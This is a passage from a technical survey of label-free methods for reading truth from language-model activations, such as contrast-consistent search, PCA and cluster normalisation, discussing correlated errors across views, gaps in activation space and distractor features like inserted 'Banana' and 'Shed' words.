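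Token positions have much the same problem. "Paris is in France" can't be true or false until its last word, so activations at earlier tokens are not sufficient. Activations after the end of the statement may be sufficient, but they all draw on the same earlier tokens. Experiments with contrastive eigenproblems showed that the full stop and the answer word can differ in how strongly they represent truth. That might make truth easier to read at one position than the other, but the errors at the two positions could still be dependent.

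A model's errors on the two halves of a contrast pair are probably related, even though it reads them as separate texts. In a model that reads from left to right, the activations for the question are identical in both halves, and only the answer word differs. If the model has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, we should expect it to misjudge both "Is Sydney the capital of Australia? Yes" and the same question with "No".

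Blum and Mitchell's graph shows that contrast pairs are far from independent. Each "Yes" text occurs with exactly one "No" text, so every question forms a separate piece of the graph, and each piece can have either label. Four questions give four pieces and 2⁴ = 16 labelings, the number that Farquhar and colleagues' first theorem allows. Independence would allow only four labelings. Grouping the questions by topic doesn't produce expansion either, because a "Yes" text about chemistry always occurs with a "No" text about chemistry, so the pairing can't carry a label from one topic to another. If a probe trained on one topic works on others, the reason must be the way the model represents truth.

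Paraphrases have a similar graph, since every version of a question is about the same thing. They may still help with errors caused by the wording, such as a misread double negative, but they won't help where the model lacks the knowledge.

One result is discouraging for the use of different prompts as independent views. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models judge which of two responses was better and compared their choices with those recorded in the dataset. Their main set of judges consisted of five open-weight models, each with two prompt styles, one asking for a direct comparison and the other for a rating of each response. These styles differ more than paraphrases usually do. Yet on the RewardBench benchmark, judges with different prompt styles had errors as strongly correlated as judges with the same style (difference 0.000, 95% interval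 −0.014 to 0.014).

Asking the same model several times gives even less independent evidence. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.51 million answers to 529 estimation problems from 15 open-weight models. On a given question, one model's answers varied independently around their average, but that average was usually far from the correct value. As a result, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906 across questions. Averaging thirty answers reduced the error by only 1.7% in the median model. It would have reduced the error by 74–79% if the answers had also been unbiased on each question.

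The same distinction matters for probes. The theorems require readings that are independent given the truth, across all the questions. Rerunning a model or rewording its input can give readings that are independent given the question, but they don't meet this requirement if the same mistake recurs every time someone asks a particular question.

### Outputs against probes

A model's answer and a probe on its activations might fail for different reasons. The answer depends on what text is likely to follow, and a probe may avoid some of that influence. In the earlier experiment with misleading prefixes, UnifiedQA's direct answers got worse while CCS did not. But the model computes its answer from the same activations, so a fact it has learned wrongly should affect both.

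In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) compared models' own answers with those of linear probes trained with labels on last-layer activations. They used GPT2-XL and GPT-J, which are small and old by current standards, and tested them on yes-or-no search questions (BoolQ), science exam questions (SciQ) and factual claims (CREAK). On SciQ, GPT-J's own answers were 84.1% accurate and the probe's were 88.6% accurate. The difference was much larger on CREAK, where the accuracies were 50.4% and 71.0%.

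The probes' advantage did not come mainly from cases where the model was confidently wrong and the probe confidently right. Such cases were common only on CREAK. On the other datasets, when the two disagreed, at least one usually had low confidence. On BoolQ and SciQ, the model's answer was right and the probe wrong almost as often as the reverse.

So the answer and the probe make partly different errors, and a weighted average of them beat the probe alone in four of six combinations of model and dataset. The average reached 90.5% for GPT-J on SciQ, but the other gains were small, and the researchers used 500 labeled examples to choose the weights. Views can also complement each other without being independent. For the three-view method, we would need to compare how often the answer and the probe are wrong together with the product of their error rates, separately for true and false statements.

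### Other models as views

Separately trained models are the best candidates so far for independent views because they share no activations. But they share much of their training text and many of the misconceptions in it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On HELM, which had 71 models and over 14,000 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question has three wrong options, so random choices among them would agree one third of the time. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, the models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they had different architectures and came from different companies.

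The one-third baseline assumes that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen, but some are surely more likely than others. The measure also covers only which wrong answer models choose, not how often they are wrong on the same question. On a true-or-false question, two wrong models always agree because there is only one wrong answer, so what matters is how often both are wrong.

Hossain and colleagues measured whether language models make independent errors when they judge pairs of responses. On 400 RewardBench pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were 91–93% accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. Their majority vote was 93.3% accurate, whereas three independent judges with 92% accuracy would reach about 98%.

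The three-view method would have overestimated the judges' accuracy here. At an error rate of 8% and a correlation of 0.56, two judges are both wrong on about 4.8% of pairs and disagree on about 6.5%. With that disagreement rate for all three judges, the formula gives an error rate of 3.4%, less than half the actual rate.

These correlations are imperfect evidence about truth, because the answer key recorded which response was better, and some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable disagreements with it. Errors could also be correlated because all judges fail more often on hard items. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, as measured by how the open-weight judges did, and the average correlation on RewardBench hardly changed for the whole group of six frontier judges, which included three Gemini models. On the estimation problems, Fortuna and Bertalanič found a correlation of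 0.591 between the errors of different models, and mistakes in the answer key did not explain most of it.

Agreement between models works well in other settings. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had a strong model write twelve solutions to each problem and used the answers of a panel of four models to choose among them. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, a majority vote among the twelve solutions was right 36.7% of the time. The panel's choice was right 56.7% of the time, the best possible result with those solutions. The whole panel almost never agreed on a wrong answer in competition mathematics, but it did so 3.0% of the time on graduate-level science questions and 14.3% of the time on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test.

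The difference lies partly in the number of possible wrong answers. A mathematics problem has countless wrong answers, so models that fail rarely give the same one. Liu's formula for the rate of unanimous error therefore includes a factor sᴹ, where M is the number of models and s is the probability that a model's wrong answer is the most tempting one. With four models and s = 0.5, the factor is 1/16. A true-or-false question has only one wrong answer, so s is 1 and the factor does not reduce the rate. With s = 1 and the accuracy and correlation of the three frontier judges, the formula predicts that all three will be wrong on about 3.5% of items, compared with 0.05% if they were independent. True-or-false questions, which truth probes usually deal with, are therefore the worst case for this method.

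Hossain and colleagues did find one combination that came close to independence. The errors of frontier judges and small open-weight judges had a correlation of 0.07, which is low even though the small judges made so many more errors that the correlation could not have exceeded about 0.5. The small judges were right only 66% of the time on RewardBench, so they are weak views, but the three-view method can use weak views if it has enough data. The method would also need a third view that is independent of both. Another judge from either group would not be independent, because errors within each group are strongly correlated.

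These studies of separate models all compare outputs. Probes on two models' activations could have less correlated errors than the models' answers, for example if shared habits of phrasing cause some of the errors in the answers, or their errors could be just as correlated. Kim and colleagues cite earlier findings that different networks have similar activations at similar depths, and suggest that this may explain why models make the same mistakes. A researcher could test independence directly by training a probe on each model and measuring how often the probes are wrong together, separately for true and false statements. The test should include statements on which popular belief is mistaken, because shared errors are most likely there. It requires labels, so it cannot establish independence for questions that nobody can label.

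## Are true and false statements separated by a gap in activation space?

Low-density separation needs only one view of each example, so it avoids shared errors between views. It requires that most examples lie in dense groups, that each group belongs to one class, and that few examples lie between groups. If true and false statements form such groups in activation space, a method could find the boundary between them by looking for the sparse region.

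### Looking for the empty region

Unlabeled examples show where data points lie but not which class they belong to. *Generalization Error Bounds in Semi-supervised Classification Under the Cluster Assumption* (Rigollet, 2007) points out that they can help a classifier only if some assumption connects the two. The cluster assumption, which Rigollet credits to Seeger (2000), is that points in the same cluster tend to belong to the same class. This implies that the boundary between classes should run where points are sparse, not through a cluster. *Semi-Supervised Classification by Low Density Separation* (Chapelle and Zien, 2005) proposes a method based on this second form of the assumption. *Semi-supervised Learning via Gaussian Processes* (2005) uses the same idea and adds a "null category" between the two classes, where it assumes that data are sparser.

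Entropy minimisation, which Grandvalet and Bengio proposed in 2005, turns the assumption into a training penalty. A classifier learns from a few labeled examples and also pays for uncertain predictions on unlabeled ones. If it gives an example probability p of belonging to the first class, the penalty is the entropy:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Points near the boundary get probabilities near 0.5, where entropy is highest, so moving the boundary to a region with few points can lower the total entropy.

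The confidence loss in CCS does the same job. If a probe is perfectly consistent, p(No) equals 1 − p(Yes), and the confidence loss is the square of whichever is smaller, p or 1 − p. Both penalties fall as the probability moves away from 0.5:

| Probability | Entropy (bits) | Confidence loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.0001 |

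Entropy minimisation also uses labeled examples to guide the classifier, whereas CCS uses none. Both penalties can be lowered just by scaling up a linear probe. Multiplying its weights and constant by ten leaves its boundary where it was but makes every score ten times as large, which moves the probabilities towards 0 or 1. With large enough weights, any boundary that doesn't pass exactly through a data point has a penalty close to zero. The penalties therefore favor gaps only if something limits the size of the weights, such as a short training run.

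### Where a gap is visible

The best pictures of a gap come from Marks and Tegmark. They plotted the activations of LLaMA-2 models at the full stop after each statement, using PCA, which ignores labels, to find the two directions of greatest variation. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, true and false statements fell into visibly separate groups, even though each statement was presented alone, with no prompt suggesting that truth mattered. The first direction for statements about cities also separated true from false in other datasets, including some with more varied and less tidy statements.

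However, Marks and Tegmark built their main datasets so that little except truth would vary, with all statements in a dataset sharing a topic and sentence pattern. Even so, in the 7-billion-parameter model, number comparisons clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". When activations were taken at the last word instead of the full stop, statements ending in "China" sometimes formed a cluster, whether or not they were true.

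Models may learn to separate true statements from false ones because doing so helps them predict text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a very small model on text that grouped true statements together and false statements together, so that knowing whether one statement was true helped to predict the next. The model first memorized individual facts and only much later learned to separate true from false linearly. The paper also reports supporting evidence from pretrained language models. If real models learn the distinction this way, we should expect it mainly for facts they have memorized. Linear separation also does not guarantee a clear gap, because many statements could still lie close to the boundary.

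Burns and colleagues looked for a gap in more varied data. Their "bimodal salience search" takes the difference between the two activations in each contrast pair and looks for a direction along which these differences form two clumps, one on each side of zero. It minimizes the following loss:

loss = (variance of scores below 0 + variance of scores at or above 0) / variance of all scores

The loss is zero if all the scores on each side are identical. Dividing by the total variance makes the loss independent of scale. Burns and colleagues wanted this because a network can stretch one direction in a layer and compensate in the next layer without changing its behavior, so raw variance is partly arbitrary.

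On average, the bimodal search was about as accurate as PCA on the same differences. But on T0, which Burns and colleagues left out of their averages, the search reached 79.0% accuracy and PCA 65.3%, so the direction with two clumps followed truth much better than the direction with the most variance. Burns and colleagues conclude that true and false examples are often well clustered in the space of differences.

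These accuracies don't measure how empty the middle was. Scores spread evenly from −1 to 1 have no gap, yet their loss is 0.5, lower than the 0.73 of a bell curve centred on zero. Finding a gap in the training data is also too easy when there are more dimensions than questions. If the difference vectors have no linear dependence except the one that mean subtraction creates, then for any division of the questions into groups of n₁ and n₂, some direction gives every question in the first group a score of n₂ and every question in the second a score of −n₁. These scores sum to zero, as mean subtraction requires, and are identical within each group, so the loss is zero.

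This argument applies to both UnifiedQA and GPT-J with one prompt wording, but not to the main results, which pool several wordings. Still, it means that a gap is evidence of something in the model only if it reappears on new questions.

### Pairs can differ where texts do not cluster

A gap between the differences is not the same as a gap between true and false texts. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows et al., 2023) plotted the activations of a small T5 model on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ. CCS's boundary, where its output is 0.5, did not cleanly separate true texts from false ones.

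CCS can still answer correctly because it compares the two texts in a pair. Suppose texts about sport score around 5, texts about medicine score around −5, and in every pair the true text scores 1 point higher than the false one. The boundary at zero separates sport from medicine, but comparing the members of each pair gives the right answer every time. So CCS needs the differences within pairs to point in a consistent direction, but it doesn't need true texts to form a cluster.

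Fry and colleagues also looked at how confident the CCS outputs were. UnifiedQA has an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that produces the answer. On BoolQ, a dataset UnifiedQA had seen in training, the outputs for the decoder clustered near 0.5, even though the probe's answers were 97.8% accurate. The outputs for the encoder were much more confident but only 52.3% accurate. They conclude that we shouldn't interpret the outputs as probabilities.

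The decoder result is weak evidence against a gap, because outputs near 0.5 only show that the scores are small. Scores clustered tightly around 0.1 and −0.1 would have a clear gap between them, but the outputs would be about 0.52 and 0.48. The encoder result is more worrying, because CCS found a boundary that gave confident outputs but had almost nothing to do with the correct answers. Information about truth was available in the same activations, since a probe trained with labels reached 88.8% on them and PCA reached 78.0%.

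It's also unclear how much CCS selects for a gap in practice. Fry and colleagues designed a simpler loss that favors moving the texts in a pair apart and keeping their midpoint near zero. The version that best imitated CCS put at least 90% of the weight on the midpoint term, which is closer to CCS's consistency loss than to its confidence loss. Its directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.63 with those of CCS, compared with 0.78 between separate CCS runs. The heavy weight on midpoints seems to conflict with the finding that the confidence loss alone does nearly as well as the full loss on Llama-2-7b. But the models were different, and the weights are hard to interpret because midpoints and separations can vary on different scales.

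### Statements that are neither true nor false for the model

Ideally, a statement that the model cannot classify as true or false would fall between the true and false groups, where a probe could label it undecided. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) tested this with statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." A model cannot have learned anything about these places, so for the model the statement is neither true nor false. The tests covered 16 open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters, and used statements about cities, medicines and word meanings.

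Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained several probes on only true and false statements, then used conformal prediction to let the probes abstain. This method compares a new score with the scores of labeled examples and returns every label that remains plausible. Unless it returned exactly one label, they counted the answer as "neither". The probes still often confidently classified the invented statements as true or false.

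The activations did contain the missing information, but in other directions. A probe trained on all three classes could recognize the "neither" statements. Its directions for "true" and "false" were far from opposite. They averaged 1.93 on a measure that is 1 when both lie on a single axis and 2 when they are at right angles and equally strong.

If statements form three groups, they can be split in two in three ways: true against the rest, false against the rest, or known against unknown. A label-free search for a gap could find the split between known and unknown. However, the unknown statements may form a separate group partly because of their strange names. A model could detect that "Staakess" is an unfamiliar string without representing that it lacks the relevant knowledge. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their invented statements need checking against more natural examples,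 such as statements about events after a model's training.

Canavan and colleagues used statements that are familiar but have no correct answer. They mixed solutions to GSM8K mathematics problems, which are either right or wrong, with normative political claims, for example about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give correct solutions high scores, incorrect ones low scores, and political claims scores in between. The model was Llama 3.1 70B, and the researchers measured success with a quantity they call relative confidence:

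relative confidence = ½ Var(maths) / Var(all)

Var(all) = ½ Var(maths) + ½ Var(politics) + ¼ (mean of maths − mean of politics)²

Here Var is the variance of the scores. Relative confidence is 1 if half the solutions are correct, correct solutions score 1, incorrect ones score −1, and all political claims score 0. It is 0.5 if solutions and political claims have the same distribution of scores.

Every label-free method scored below 0.6, and so did every easy-to-hard method, which trains on easy questions with known answers. Some of these methods still ranked the mathematics solutions well, placing a randomly chosen correct solution above a randomly chosen incorrect one more than 80% of the time.

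If the two means are equal, a figure of 0.6 means that the political scores have two thirds of the variance of the mathematics scores, and a lower figure means that they have more. But a large difference between the means also lowers relative confidence, even if the political scores hardly vary. CCS failed in this way because it largely separated mathematics from politics. By contrast, a prompting method in which the model repeatedly labels its own examples ranked the solutions well but gave political claims confident scores. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that their mixture is unrealistic and that the obvious difference between its two halves caused some of the failures.

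CCS training can make this problem worse because its confidence loss penalizes the desired behavior. An ideal probe gives 0.5 to both versions of a political claim, so its confidence loss on that claim is 0.25. If half the training set is political, its average loss is at least 0.125. A probe that confidently accepts left-wing claims and rejects right-wing ones can have a loss of zero on the same claims.

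This cannot be the whole explanation, since the easy-to-hard probe had no confidence loss and also scored below 0.6. It was trained on number comparisons, which all have definite answers, so it had no examples of open questions. A probe trained with labels, and with a target of 0.5 for political claims, did well. The activations evidently contain the information a probe needs to treat political claims differently, but the other methods did not train their probes to use it.

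### Should the gap close on hard questions?

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the statements to which it gives a probability of 70% are true. A calibrated model should often be unsure about hard questions. If a probe measures this graded confidence, many hard statements will lie near the probe's boundary, where low-density separation requires there to be few.

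A short calculation shows how strong this effect must be. Suppose a calibrated model answers 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and let f be the share on which it is at least 90% sure of its answer. It is at least 50% sure on the rest, so

0.7 ≥ 0.9f + 0.5(1 − f)

which means that f is at most 0.5. On at least half of the questions, the model must be less than 90% sure. If its accuracy were 55%, the share of confident answers could be no more than one in eight.

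Some evidence fits this argument. Burns and colleagues speculate that their probe for product reviews transferred so well because correct and incorrect answers differ more in the activations for easy tasks. Separation also seems to depend on the task in Fry and colleagues' results for GPT-Neo, an older and fairly weak model. Probes trained with labels reached 88.0% on product reviews and 82.3% on film reviews, but only 58.0% on BoolQ and 55.8% on RTE, a test of whether one text implies another. The last two accuracies are so close to chance that there can hardly have been a clear linear gap between true and false on those tasks. But this may be because GPT-Neo did not compute the answers, rather than because it represented graded uncertainty about them.

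The experiments on invented places and political claims suggest the opposite. A model has no basis for deciding whether Staakess is in Marbate, but probes often placed such statements firmly on one side of the boundary between true and false. Perhaps models represent their preferred answer separately from their confidence in it. A probe that read only the preferred answer would still show two groups on hard questions, with few statements in between.

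Even a clear gap between the groups would not satisfy the cluster assumption on hard questions. If the model favors the wrong answer on 30% of them, 30% of the statements are in the wrong group and may be far from the boundary. So on hard questions the condition fails for truth, because either the region between the groups is not sparse or each group mixes true and false statements. The condition could still hold for what the model takes to be true, since a false statement that the model accepts would then belong with the other statements it accepts.

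Invented and political statements are imperfect substitutes for hard questions, because hard questions have correct answers. A more direct test would take questions with known answers, sort them by how often the model gets them right, and measure how many statements lie near the boundary at each level of difficulty. The questions would have to be different from those used to fit the probe, since a probe with many dimensions can create a gap in its training data.

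### Seven ways to split four clusters

Even where there is a clear gap, it may not be the one between true and false. Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities and their negations provide a simple example, because truth is not the only property that varies. They suggest that models may also represent "close association", meaning how strongly two things such as a city and a country go together:

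| Statement | True? | Closely associated? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Spain. | No | No |
| Paris is not in France. | No | Yes |
| Paris is not in Spain. | Yes | No |

If a model represents both truth and association strongly, the statements form four clusters at the corners of a rectangle, with truth along one side and association along the other. There are (2⁴ − 2)/2 = 7 ways to divide four clusters into two groups without splitting a cluster. Four of them separate one cluster from the other three. The remaining three put two clusters on each side, dividing the statements by truth, by association, or by whether they contain "not". All seven boundaries avoid the dense regions, so all seven are consistent with the cluster assumption.

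If we also assume that the clusters are equally large and know that half the statements are true, only the three even splits remain. Requiring a linear boundary leaves only the splits by truth and by association. It rules out the split by "not", which groups opposite corners of the rectangle. If a linear score is positive at two opposite corners, it is also positive at the midpoint between them. But the other two corners have the same midpoint, so the score would also have to be negative there.

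A real model probably has a separate direction for "not". If so, the clusters no longer form a flat rectangle, and a linear boundary could divide the statements that way too. Subtracting the average activation of each group, plain and negated, from the statements in that group removes this direction, and CCS does the same for its "Yes" and "No" texts. But the researcher has to know in advance which texts belong to which group, so they can't do this for a property they haven't thought of.

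Marks and Tegmark found signs of this in the 13-billion-parameter model. In early layers, the direction from false to true for plain statements was roughly opposite to the one for negated statements, as we would expect if association dominates. A boundary across the widest gap would then put "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" on the same side. In a middle layer, the two directions were roughly at right angles, as they would be if truth and association were about equally strong. In later layers they lined up, so a single boundary could separate true from false in both sets. The widest gap can therefore reflect association in one layer and truth in another layer of the same model, depending on which feature is more salient there.

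The number of ways to split the data grows quickly with the number of features. Three independent yes-or-no features produce eight clusters, which can be divided into two groups in 127 ways, 35 of which put four clusters in each group. If the clusters lie at the corners of a box, a linear boundary can produce seven of these even splits. Three follow a single feature each, and the other four follow a majority vote among the three features, sometimes with a feature reversed. More unlabeled statements would locate all of these boundaries more precisely, but would not show which of them is truth.

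## When do surface features win over truth?

When several features each divide the statements cleanly, a label-free method tends to find the one that is strongest in the activations. This is easiest to work out for PCA on contrast pairs, which finds the direction in which the differences between "Yes" and "No" activations vary most.

### Strength and balance

Suppose that only two features matter. Along one direction, the difference within a pair is +2 if the correct answer is "Yes" and −2 if it is "No". Along another direction, at right angles to the first, the difference is +3 or −3 depending on a distractor, a feature that has nothing to do with truth. Call 2 and 3 the strengths of the two features. Every direction also contains random noise with a variance of 1. If both features are balanced, so that each value occurs on half of the questions, the variances are:

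truth: 2² + 1 = 5

distractor: 3² + 1 = 10

A direction between the two, at an angle φ from the truth direction, has a variance of

4 cos²φ + 9 sin²φ + 1 = 5 + 5 sin²φ

The variance is largest at 90 degrees, so PCA returns the distractor direction alone, and the resulting probe is right about truth only half the time. If the noise follows a bell curve, a probe along the truth direction would be right about 98% of the time. PCA would still return the distractor direction if the distractor's strength fell from 3 to 2.1, but at 1.9 it would return the truth direction. A small change in relative strength can therefore raise the probe's accuracy from 50% to about 98%.

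The failure is harder to notice if the distractor correlates with truth. If they agree on 75% of questions, PCA's direction tilts slightly towards truth, but the probe still gives the distractor's answer on about 99% of questions. Its accuracy on truth is about 76%, which would look like a moderate success on a benchmark.

Balance matters as much as strength. If a feature of strength a takes its positive value on a share p of the questions, its variance is

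4a²p(1 − p)

Truth with a strength of 2 has a variance of 4 when half of the correct answers are "Yes", 1.44 when 90% are, and about 0.16 when 99% are. The variance falls because mean subtraction removes whatever the pairs have in common, which includes most of the truth signal when nearly all correct answers are "Yes". At 99%, a balanced distractor with a strength of only 0.5 has more variance (0.25) than truth. Rare distractors do little harm. By the same formula, a feature of strength 3 that marks 1% of the questions has a variance of 0.36, compared with 4 for balanced truth.

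CCS does not maximise variance directly, but it leans the same way, because large scores with opposite signs also give a low CCS loss.

### "Banana" and "Shed"

Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding a distractor. They asked whether film reviews were positive or negative, so the two texts in each contrast pair ended in "positive" and "negative". They then added "Banana" to both texts for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" to both texts for the rest. The added word was unrelated to the review, and it split the dataset evenly because an even split gives a distractor the most variance.

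CCS, PCA and k-means all classified the reviews well without the extra words, using activations from layer 30 of Chinchilla. Adding "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each review reduced their accuracy to 50%, which is chance level. PCA and k-means instead sorted the reviews accurately by which word had been added. CCS's results depended on the random starting weights, and over 50 runs, many of its probes identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

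The activations still contained the correct answer. A plot of the three strongest directions showed one large division by inserted word and a less prominent one by sentiment. The calculation above predicts this pattern when the distractor is stronger than truth.

The outcome depended on the task and the model. On questions about a text's topic, truth lay along the strongest direction in Chinchilla's activations and the inserted word along the second strongest. PCA and k-means did well on this task, while some CCS runs found truth and others found the word. The inserted word had less effect with T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, though CCS still sometimes learned it. With the original T5, every label-free method was near chance on the topic task, even though a probe trained with labels could solve it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the information was present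 but not salient enough for the label-free methods to find.

The methods behaved in much the same way when the extra text was a character's stated opinion of the review instead of a random "Banana". Few real datasets contain anything as crude as the random word, but a researcher may not notice subtler patterns. The theorems on the CCS loss imply that the researcher would not be able to detect the mistake from the training loss.

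### Why the word doesn't cancel out

To produce this result, the inserted word must affect the two texts in a pair differently, even though both end in it. If "Banana" only added a fixed vector to the activation, it would add the same vector for both texts, and taking the difference would remove it.

To see what that could be, let a be +1 if the text gives the answer "positive" and −1 if it gives "negative". Let b be +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed", and let r be +1 if the review really is positive and −1 if it is negative. Suppose that the activation is a sum of five vectors, each multiplied by +1 or −1:

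activation = a·A + b·B + r·R + ab·X + ar·T

The vectors A, B and R represent the answer word, the inserted word and the review's sentiment. The product ar is +1 when the answer matches the review, so T represents truth. The product ab, a form of exclusive-or, is +1 for "positive" with "Banana" or "negative" with "Shed", and −1 for the other two combinations.

Only a changes within a pair. Subtracting the "negative" activation from the "positive" one gives

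difference = 2A + 2b·X + 2r·T

B and R have cancelled, and subtracting the average difference removes 2A. This leaves one term that depends on the inserted word and one that depends on the review. If X is longer than T, PCA will sort the pairs by inserted word. Truth and the distractor both survive the subtraction because each combines the answer with something else. We therefore can't solve the problem by removing everything that interacts with the answer word, since that would remove truth too.

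This explanation requires models to have a direction like X, although it's hard to see why a model would need to record whether exactly one of "positive" and "Banana" occurs. In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) cite evidence that models do represent such combinations. It comes from Marks (2024), who had expected to show that they don't. Marks took statements about cities and their negations, and put "Alice:" before half of them and "Bob:" before the rest. A linear probe on the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model could detect, almost without error, whether a statement had exactly one of two features, the prefix "Alice:" and the word "not". The same held for random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

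Marks could still read the combination of "Alice" and "not" after subtracting separate averages for plain and negated statements, as CCS does for "Yes" and "No" texts. When he shuffled the model's weights, a probe for the combination did no better than is possible with only the two separate features. So the direction comes from something the model learns in training, not just from having thousands of dimensions.

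It is less clear why training has this effect. Exclusive-or directions may be useful for later computations, or they may be a side effect of how a model handles several features at once. For example, if the model's representation of "Alice" changes slightly but consistently when "not" is also present, a linear probe can detect the difference.

In Marks's data the combination was a weak feature, appearing only from about the sixth strongest direction onwards, while "not" lay along the first and "Alice" along the third. In the "Banana" experiment, by contrast, the distractor came first. Taking differences within pairs cancels most of the strongest features, including the topic, the review and the inserted word, so a combination that was weak in the original activations may be the strongest feature left.

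### Normalising each cluster separately

Laurito and colleagues use this account to repair the method. Their procedure, cluster normalisation, has four steps:

1. Average the two activations in each contrast pair.
2. Group the pairs by running a clustering algorithm on these averages.
3. Within each group, subtract the mean of the "Yes" activations from each of them and divide by their standard deviation, then do the same for the "No" activations.
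4. Train CCS or run PCA on the result as usual.

In the notation above, the average of a pair is b·B + r·R, because the terms containing the变量 a cancel. If the inserted word is prominent, the averages form a "Banana" group and a "Shed" group. Within the "Banana" group, b is always +1, so every difference contains the same 2X. Subtracting the group's mean removes 2X, and only the truth term 2r·T still varies.

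The repair depends on what the pairs in each group have in common. The average also contains r·R, the sentiment of the review. If the algorithm grouped the pairs by sentiment instead of by inserted word, r would be constant within each group and subtracting the mean would remove truth. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the averages contain no information about the correct answer. They say this seems to hold in practice but may need more investigation.

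Their main results are for Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. They applied cluster normalisation only to the training data, so the probes had to work on test data with the ordinary normalisation. The table gives accuracies in percent, with "CN" for cluster normalisation:

| Test | PCA | PCA with CN | CCS | CCS with CN | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews with inserted words | 51 | 81 | 53 | 77 | 94 |
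| Film reviews with a stated opinion | 68 | 69 | 56 | 77 | 85 |
| True or false claims, plain prompt | 66 | 66 | 66 | 65 | 81 |
| True or false claims, "professor" prompt | 79 | 79 | 76 | 76 | 81 |

Cluster normalisation recovered most of the accuracy lost to the inserted words, and it also helped on average across six models. The gains were generally smaller with a stated opinion, and the probes for one model, Phi-2, did worse with normalisation than without it.

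The last two rows show a problem that cluster normalisation did not solve. The claims come from a dataset that includes many common misconceptions. In the "professor" version, the prompt attributes the assessment of these claims to a careful expert. This wording raised PCA's accuracy from 66% to 79%, with or without cluster normalisation. No distractor differed from question to question, so grouping the questions had nothing to remove.

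With inserted words, the repaired probes still scored well below the probe trained with labels, which reached 94%. One possible reason is that models also represent a combination of truth and the inserted word. Such a feature separates true from false in one direction for "Banana" and in the opposite direction for "Shed", so subtracting each group's mean doesn't remove it. A probe that followed this feature would be right for one word and wrong for the other.

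### Cues in mathematics problems

More realistic distractors may not form convenient clusters. Canavan and colleagues added three kinds of cue to GSM8K mathematics problems and tested label-free methods on Llama 3.1 8B. Each question came with one correct and one incorrect solution, and the model had to judge the claim that the first solution was more correct than the second. The cue always favored or marked one of the two solutions, chosen at random:

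- Agreement: the prompt says that a professor gave the same numerical answer as that solution.
- Punctuation: the solution has extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops.
- Tense: the solution is in the past or future tense instead of the present.

Agreement lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Altering punctuation changed most methods' accuracy by at most 5 points, and altering tense changed it by at most 2. So the cue about who is right lowered accuracy much more than the two that only change the style.

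Canavan and colleagues suggest that agreement is the most salient of the three cues to the model. That fits the variance calculation, but they infer each cue's salience from the size of the drop, so the drops can't also be evidence that salience explains them. A better test would measure how much each cue makes the pair differences vary, then use that to predict the drop.

Cluster normalisation did not noticeably improve either CCS or PCA with the agreement cue. This may be because the professor gives a different number in each problem. In the "Banana" experiment, half of the texts share a word, which is an obvious feature for the clustering algorithm to detect. With the agreement cue, the model has to compare the professor's number with the two solutions, and the averages may depend mostly on the subject of the problem instead.

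### Political leaning and toxicity

Methods can also find features that are already in the data instead of truth. LIAR is a collection of political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, each labeled for factual correctness and political stance. The two labels are uncorrelated. Every method's answers matched the stance labels better than the correctness labels when the prompt was about whether a statement was left-wing, and nearly every method's answers still did when the prompt was about whether the statement was factually correct.

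Civil Comments, a collection of comments from a news site, showed a similar pattern. When the model was asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, most methods' answers matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better. Asking the model about the right property isn't enough to make a label-free method find it.

Political leaning and toxicity are not surface features in the way that punctuation is. A model has to understand a comment to some extent to recognize that it is toxic, so methods that filter out superficial features would not solve the problem.

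On LIAR, political leaning may be unusually strong in the activations, or truth may be unusually weak because an 8-billion-parameter model often can't distinguish politicians' true claims from their false ones. If a model can't distinguish them at all, its truth strength is zero and any distractor will win.

Variance in the activations can't be the whole explanation, because "bootstrapped few-shot" prompting uses only the model's outputs and also failed on LIAR. In this method, the model repeatedly labels its own examples. On Civil Comments, however, it was the only method that didn't fail.

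The exceptions on LIAR were ensembles of PCA directions, which add up the scores from 128 or 256 directions, so truth can contribute even if it isn't the strongest direction. One version sets the sign of each direction by whether it agrees with the ensemble so far on more than half of the examples. Another sets the weights using easy questions with known answers. But the PCA ensembles failed on Civil Comments, and without labels a researcher would not know which of the two datasets a new one resembles.

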